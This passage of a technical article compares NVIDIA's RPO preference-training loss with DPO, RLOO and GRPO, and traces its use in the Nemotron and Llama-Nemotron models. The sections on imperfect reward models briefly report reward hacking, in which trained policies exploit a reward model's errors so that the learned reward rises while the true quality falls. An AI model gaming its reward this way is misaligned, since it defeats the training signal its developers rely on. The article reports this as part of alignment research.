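| RPO-sqloo, offline, 2 responses | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
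| RPO-bwd, online, 4 responses | 78.6% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| RLOO, online, 4 responses | 77.9% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 76.1% |

Offline, RPO-bwd did not beat DPO. At 8B, the differences between the two methods, averaged over three runs, were within the margins of error. At 70B, DPO was ahead on both sets of prompts, by 3.0 points and 1.3 points, but Sun and colleagues had the resources for only one run per method. They also ran offline RPO-bwd on the 70B model as the first round of a separate experiment, where it scored 75.9% on the test prompts, compared with 78.7% in the run compared with DPO. Two runs of nominally the same method therefore differed by about as much as RPO-bwd and DPO did. Sun and colleagues think the two methods perform similarly when well tuned.

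This setting favoured RPO. The model that supplied the reward gaps was also the judge, so the gaps contained no errors, and DPO didn't have access to them. One possible reason the extra information didn't help is the choice of pairs. The best of several responses is usually clearly better than a random one, so the dataset probably had few of the near-ties that RPO was designed for.

The other is the scale of the rewards. At 70B, a rise of about 0.3 in average reward was enough to win roughly 80% of comparisons, which suggests that two responses to the same prompt typically differed by a few tenths of a point. With $\eta = 1$, a gap of 0.3 gives a soft label of 0.57. With $\eta = 30$, also within the range Sun and colleagues searched, it gives 0.9999. Tuning could therefore have made RPO-bwd nearly the same as DPO.

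RPO-sqloo, whose loss with two responses is the same as Distill DPO's, did clearly worse than DPO at both model sizes. Matching the reward gap is therefore no advantage in itself, and the choice of distance matters. Using four stored responses instead of two made no consistent difference to either version of RPO. The choice of prompts mattered about as much as the choice between DPO and RPO-bwd. When Sun and colleagues replaced the real prompts with synthetic ones, the 8B win rate on the test prompts fell from 70.5% to 67.3%.

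### Online training and repeated rounds

Generating new responses during training helped much more than changing the offline loss. With four responses per prompt, online training raised the win rate of RPO-bwd on the test prompts from 70.2% to 78.6% at 8B and from 77.1% to 85.7% at 70B. The 70B online runs needed at most 250 steps of 64 prompts, about 13% of the dataset.

Online RPO-bwd also beat RLOO, which is online RPO with squared distance, by 7.2 points on the test prompts at 70B but only 0.7 at 8B. Much of the 70B difference may come from stability, since several RLOO runs crashed partway through training while every RPO-bwd run kept improving. In Sun and colleagues' learning curves, RPO-bwd gained reward faster and moved away from the reference policy more slowly, which is consistent with the softmax limiting the effect of extreme rewards.

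These results don't show that RPO beats DPO online, because Sun and colleagues ran DPO only on stored responses. Online RPO-bwd beat offline DPO by four points at 70B, but the two runs differed in both loss and data.

They also ran three rounds of training, each with a new reference policy, as NVIDIA had for Nemotron-4. The win rates on the test prompts were as follows.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
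|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline, 8B | 68.0% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| RPO-bwd, offline, 70B | 75.9% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| RPO-bwd, online, 70B | 85.7% | 88.3% | 90.1% |

By the third round, offline training had caught up with online training on these prompts, although online training kept a small lead on AlpacaEval (93.8% against 92.2%). Between the first and third rounds, DPO gained 15.0 points and offline RPO-bwd gained 14.4. DPO therefore also improves with repetition, but the models differ in size, so these gains don't show which loss is better. Three more rounds of DPO would probably have produced some of Nemotron-4's improvement over its DPO checkpoint.

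### When the reward model is wrong

In practice nobody has access to a perfect judge. To simulate that, Sun and colleagues trained new reward models on the preference dataset and used them for online training, keeping the original reward model as the judge. At 70B almost all of the improvement disappeared, with RPO-bwd winning 52.9% of comparisons on the test prompts and RLOO winning 52.6%. At 8B both won 57.3%.

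The cause was reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. As training went on, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The two losses did about equally badly, so the more stable updates of RPO-bwd did not prevent reward hacking. Offline DPO, trained on the same preference data without a reward model, had achieved an 81.7% win rate at 70B.

Sun and colleagues tested learned reward models only online. Their offline RPO runs all used the true reward gaps, so they didn't test the case closest to Nemotron-4, which is offline RPO with gaps from an imperfect reward model. Training on a stored dataset limits reward hacking, because the policy can't search for new responses that the reward model scores too highly. But errors in the stored gaps would still give RPO wrong targets.

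They advised developers to use iterative online RPO-bwd when a strong reward model or a reliable checker is available, and iterative offline RPO-bwd when there is enough money for human labelling. The online results support the first recommendation, at least when compared with RLOO. The second has less support, since offline RPO-bwd did no better than DPO even with perfect reward gaps, and human rankings alone don't provide those gaps.

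### Comparisons on other models

NVIDIA compared RPO and DPO again while developing *Nemotron-H* (2025), a family of models that replace most of a standard Transformer's attention layers with Mamba layers, which need less compute. The team first trained two experimental 8B models on identical data, one a standard Transformer and one a hybrid. After SFT, it tried several rounds of offline RPO and several rounds of DPO, using a dataset of 200,000 pairs. It found only marginal differences between the methods. The best Transformer came from three rounds of RPO and the best hybrid from two rounds of DPO.

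This is closer to the missing Nemotron-4 experiment than anything else NVIDIA has published, because the team ran both methods for repeated rounds and judged the results on ordinary benchmarks. But NVIDIA gave no scores for RPO and DPO on the same model. The two winners had similar scores (on IFEval, 74.3% for the Transformer and 74.7% for the hybrid), but they differ in architecture as well as loss.

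Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test from outside NVIDIA, in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. Across the three models and two benchmarks, RPO came first in one of six comparisons, Llama on AlpacaEval, and Viano and colleagues described its performance in the other five as sub-optimal. Two methods they had devised themselves won those five, and DPO won none.

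Their most consistent method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from the implicit gap inside DPO's sigmoid, much like the offset that Amini and colleagues proposed. They tuned this multiple on Zephyr, and across five values the AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 11.7% to 23.4%, compared with 15.1% before preference training. One badly chosen setting could easily put a method near the bottom of such a ranking. Viano and colleagues called RPO difficult to tune, so its results at this size may partly reflect its settings.

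RPO did better on the much smaller SmolLM2 models, for which the competing methods were retuned. It was one of the two best methods at 135 million parameters and matched two of the paper's own methods at 360 million. At 1.7 billion, RDPO was clearly ahead of all the other methods.

There is also some doubt about which loss they tested. Viano and colleagues write the KL divergence in the opposite order to NVIDIA, with the policy's distribution first. Both versions are zero at $a = b$, but the gradient with respect to the implicit gap changes:

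$$\text{NVIDIA: } \sigma(a) - \sigma(b) \qquad\qquad \text{Reversed: } \sigma(a)\big(1-\sigma(a)\big)(a-b)$$

Suppose the target is 0.5 and the policy's implicit gap has overshot to 6. NVIDIA's version pulls it back with a gradient of 0.38. The reversed version's gradient is only 0.01, because the loss is almost flat that far out. Viano and colleagues blamed the tuning difficulty on a loss that isn't smooth. That explanation makes little sense for NVIDIA's version, whose gradient changes gradually and never exceeds 1 in size. It is more plausible for the reversed version, if that is what they ran.

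Viano and colleagues' theoretical results do give a reason to expect reward gaps to help. In the worst case, the amount of data DPO needs grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with a lead of 5 points loses about once in 150 comparisons, and one with a lead of 8 points about once in 3,000. Telling these leads apart therefore takes a very large number of labels, whereas ratings give the difference directly. Viano and colleagues proved that the Distill DPO loss avoids this exponential growth, both alone and combined with the DPO loss, but they have no such proof for RPO. The advantage also depends on the ratings being accurate and is proved only for the worst case, which may be why DPO kept up so well in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

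To test the effect of inaccurate ratings, Viano and colleagues swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of the pairs. RDPO got worse quickly when the ratings had a large weight, but was almost unaffected when they had a smaller one. RPO would probably be more fragile, because swapping the scores reverses its target, whereas RDPO still uses the preference label.

*MaPPO* (2025) also compares RPO, DPO, RLOO and a new method called MaPPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same starting model, prompts, reward model and training budget wherever possible. MaPPO keeps the DPO loss but uses the reward gap to scale the rejected response's contribution, so that a near-tie suppresses the rejected response less. The paper concludes that MaPPO holds up well against RPO, but MaPPO didn't come first in any of Viano and colleagues' six comparisons.

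## Which later models used RPO, and what has replaced it?

NVIDIA published code for RPO in NeMo-Aligner, its library for preference training. NVIDIA treats RPO there as a variant of DPO, so a developer sets up a DPO run and changes the setting `dpo.preference_loss`. Setting it to `rpo_bwd_kl` selects the distance used for Nemotron-4, and `rpo_sq` selects squared distance. The third option, `rpo_fwd_kl`, swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence, as Viano and colleagues did when they wrote out the loss.

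The rewards go in two fields of each training example, `chosen_reward` and `rejected_reward`, and can come from human raters or a reward model. Without them, the software uses its defaults.

Some of the guide's advice suits only DPO. NVIDIA tells users to monitor the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and says that a larger difference is better. With RPO, that is true only until the difference reaches its target. The guide also recommends β values from 0.1 to 1.0, far higher than the values NVIDIA tried when it ran DPO on Nemotron-4.

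NVIDIA trained its newest models with another library, NeMo RL, which doesn't offer RPO. Its listed algorithms include GRPO, PPO and DPO. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* describes a data format that gives each response a rank but no reward. A developer with reward scores for stored pairs would have to write the RPO loss or ignore the scores. Developers can still add an SFT loss on the chosen responses, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-4. NVIDIA's *Choose an RL Alignment Step* recommends DPO for stored preference pairs, GRPO for tasks with checkable answers, and RLHF when a reward model or judge supplies the score.

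### The models of 2025

NVIDIA used RPO in several models in 2025, including Nemotron-H-8B-Instruct, the chat version of its 8B hybrid model. After SFT, NVIDIA ran one round of offline RPO on general prompts and a second on narrow instructions like those in IFEval. It lengthened some second-round examples to as many as 32,000 tokens to preserve the model's ability to handle long inputs. For the last round, the second-round model generated both the chosen and the rejected responses, and NVIDIA added safety data.

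NVIDIA also increased the reward scale η in the last round because it improved benchmark scores. Two responses from the same model often have similar rewards, so the differences between them may have had little effect at the old scale. With KL distance, a larger η makes RPO behave more like DPO.

The finished model followed every instruction in 74.7% of IFEval prompts, compared with 73.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 72.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On MT-Bench it scored 7.90, between Llama's 7.49 and Qwen's 8.04. NVIDIA gave no scores from before the RPO rounds, so it is unclear how much those rounds contributed.

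*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes three models that NVIDIA derived from Meta's Llama 3 series, all of which let users switch step-by-step reasoning on or off. NVIDIA finished training each model with a short preference stage, but used a different method for each size.

| | Nano (8B) | Super (49B) | Ultra (253B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Offline RPO | Online RPO | GRPO |
| Length | Two rounds of up to 400 steps | Two rounds of 500 steps | 30 steps |
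| Batch size | 512 | 64 | 288 |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| β | 0.03 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

For Super, NVIDIA took prompts from HelpSteer2 and scored the responses with a 70B reward model. This is close to what Sun and colleagues recommended for developers with a strong reward model. The two rounds raised Super's Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from which NVIDIA derived Super, scored 72.9.

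Scores also rose on every other benchmark NVIDIA used except IFEval. Neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted mathematics, coding or science, and NVIDIA speculated that the training helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had. NVIDIA didn't train the same model with another algorithm, so these gains are evidence that online training with a good reward model helps, but not that RPO is better than GRPO or RLOO.

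The settings for Super left the reference policy with very little influence. With η = 3 and β = 0.00001, a reward gap of 0.1 gives a target log-ratio difference of 30,000, or 30 per token for a 1,000-token response. This is far more than a short training run could produce, so the implicit gap stays close to zero and the update depends almost entirely on the rewards. The low learning rate and the limited number of steps probably did more than β to keep the model near its starting point.

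The IFEval result contrasts with the large gain for Nemotron-4, whose prompts included checkable instructions. Super's preference stage used general chat prompts, and NVIDIA had already trained the model on checkable instructions with RLOO. NVIDIA found that improving instruction following could make conversation worse, and vice versa, so it merged checkpoints as a compromise. The final model scored 88.3 on Arena-Hard and 89.2% on IFEval with reasoning on.

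Nano allows the clearest before-and-after comparison because NVIDIA applied only RPO after SFT, in two rounds. The first round mixed examples with and without reasoning to make the model respond better to the reasoning switch. The second used the model's own responses and targeted instruction following. The scores below are percentages, and the IFEval score here is the share of individual instructions the model followed.

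| Benchmark | Reasoning on, before RPO | Reasoning on, after | Reasoning off, before RPO | Reasoning off, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 69.9 | 79.3 | 69.9 | 82.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 53.5 | 54.1 | 33.3 | 39.4 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 95.4 | 38.0 | 36.6 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 62.5 | 61.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| AIME25-I (competition mathematics) | 51.6 | 47.1 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
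| BFCL V2 Live (tool use) | 62.9 | 63.9 | 62.6 | 63.6 |

IFEval improved most, as NVIDIA intended. The 4.5-point drop on AIME25-I amounts to less than one problem, since the test has only 15, and NVIDIA warned that AIME scores vary a lot between runs. Together with the results for Super and Nemotron-4, these results suggest that the choice of prompts largely determines whether RPO improves instruction following.

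In July 2025, NVIDIA released an updated model, Llama Nemotron Super v1.5. It used RPO with its own reward models for chat, DPO for tool calling, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for instruction following, mathematics and science. In RLVR, the reward comes from a program's check or a comparison with a known answer. NVIDIA didn't explain why it divided the training this way or give scores for the separate stages. It may have used DPO because a tool call is often simply right or wrong, in which case the size of a reward gap adds little.

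### The move to GRPO

NVIDIA had already used GRPO instead of RPO for the preference stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, with eight responses to each prompt. *Llama-Nemotron* gives no reason for the change, but convenience is a plausible one, since NVIDIA had just used about 140,000 GPU-hours to train Ultra on reasoning problems with GRPO and had built the software to run it at that scale.

The next generation of Nemotron models uses GRPO throughout. NVIDIA describes these models in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). RPO is not among the training stages of any of them.

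| Model | Date | Training after SFT | Reward source for chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | GRPO | Generative reward model based on Qwen3-235B |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | Asynchronous GRPO | Generative reward model based on Qwen3-235B that follows written principles |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Asynchronous GRPO, then distillation from specialist models | Generative reward model based on Ultra |
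| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | Asynchronous GRPO, then distillation from specialist models | More efficient version of the Ultra reward model |

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model released with 3.5 Super, had only SFT and RLVR.

In asynchronous training, some GPUs keep generating responses while others update the policy, so neither has to wait for the other. The responses can come from a slightly older policy, which NVIDIA limited to at most one update behind for Nemotron 3 Super. Asynchronous training is faster, but it does not by itself rule out RPO, which can learn from stored responses.

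NVIDIA also began to train on many kinds of task at once. Nemotron 3 Super trained on 21 environments, including mathematics, coding, safety, chat and tool use. NVIDIA found that this gave stable gains, while training on one environment at a time caused severe regressions elsewhere. Llama-Nemotron Super had a milder form of the same problem, as its separate training stages for instruction following and chat worked against each other.

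By the time of Nemotron 3 Ultra, there were so many environments that each supplied only a small part of any batch. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers, and combined their skills through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The main model, the student, writes a response, and the teacher for that subject supplies its own probability for each token. The training signal for a token is

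$$\log\pi_{teacher}(y_t) - \log\pi_{student}(y_t)$$

with both probabilities conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. A token that the teacher considers more likely than the student does becomes more likely, and the reverse. This gives feedback on every token, while RPO has only one score for the whole response. NVIDIA used the same approach for Nemotron 3.5 Super, with an "alignment teacher" for chat that it trained mainly with RLHF.

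### Generative reward models

The reward model changed along with the algorithm. The Nemotron-4 reward model read one response and directly predicted its ratings. It was replaced by a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about the responses before scoring them.

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge pairs of responses to the same prompt. The model describes the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, penalizing it according to how far its scores were from human ratings.

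During RLHF, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements, so NVIDIA arranges the responses in a ring and compares each with the next, which takes 16. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, and its reward is the average of its two scores. If two responses get equal helpfulness scores, the ranking breaks the tie. For example, if both score 4 and the ranking is 3, which slightly favours the first, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5.

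The size of a quality difference still matters, as it does in RPO, because GRPO compares numerical rewards within the group. But NVIDIA designed RPO to push nearly equal responses apart only a little, whereas the tie-breaker now always puts at least one point between responses with the same helpfulness score.

NVIDIA says it uses generative reward models because they generalize better than Bradley-Terry reward models and reduce the risk of reward hacking. RPO had not solved reward hacking in Sun and colleagues' experiments. While developing Ultra, NVIDIA observed that larger policies increasingly exploited reward models smaller or less capable than themselves. Reasoning helped, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new judge from Ultra.

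From Nemotron 3 Super onwards, the judge can also follow written principles, which NVIDIA used to guide the model's behavior on topics such as safety and its own identity. After each round of chat training for Ultra, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses and could change the principles to target them without retraining the judge. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B, instead of comparing them with one another. NVIDIA also penalized long reasoning by the judge, which made training faster.

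The four reports don't explain why NVIDIA stopped using RPO, but the evidence suggests some reasons. NVIDIA wanted to train on checkable tasks and chat together and already used GRPO for the checkable tasks, so a separate loss for chat would have needed a clear advantage to justify the extra work. NVIDIA had found little difference between RPO and DPO in offline training, and much of the gain in online training came from generating new responses, which GRPO also does. Generative reward models are unlikely to be the reason, because their scores could serve equally well as RPO's targets.

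### Use outside NVIDIA

No company other than NVIDIA appears to have published a model trained with RPO, though some may have used it without disclosing it. Outside researchers have used it mainly as a baseline, as Viano and colleagues and the MaPPO paper did.

RPO's adoption is harder to trace because other methods share the abbreviation. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025), for example, introduces Reward Partitioning Optimization, a separate method also called RPO. It also uses numerical rewards to train language models, but it normalizes them across the responses to each prompt.

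Preference training that uses the size of the reward gap has also appeared in other fields. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) applies it to combinatorial optimization, which includes problems such as finding the shortest delivery route. The method gives more weight to pairs of solutions with a larger normalized reward gap. Like RPO, it trains less strongly on near-ties, but it uses the gap to weight the preference loss rather than as a target. In these problems, a program can calculate the exact difference between two solutions with very little computation, so the method avoids the reward-model errors that can affect RPO training.
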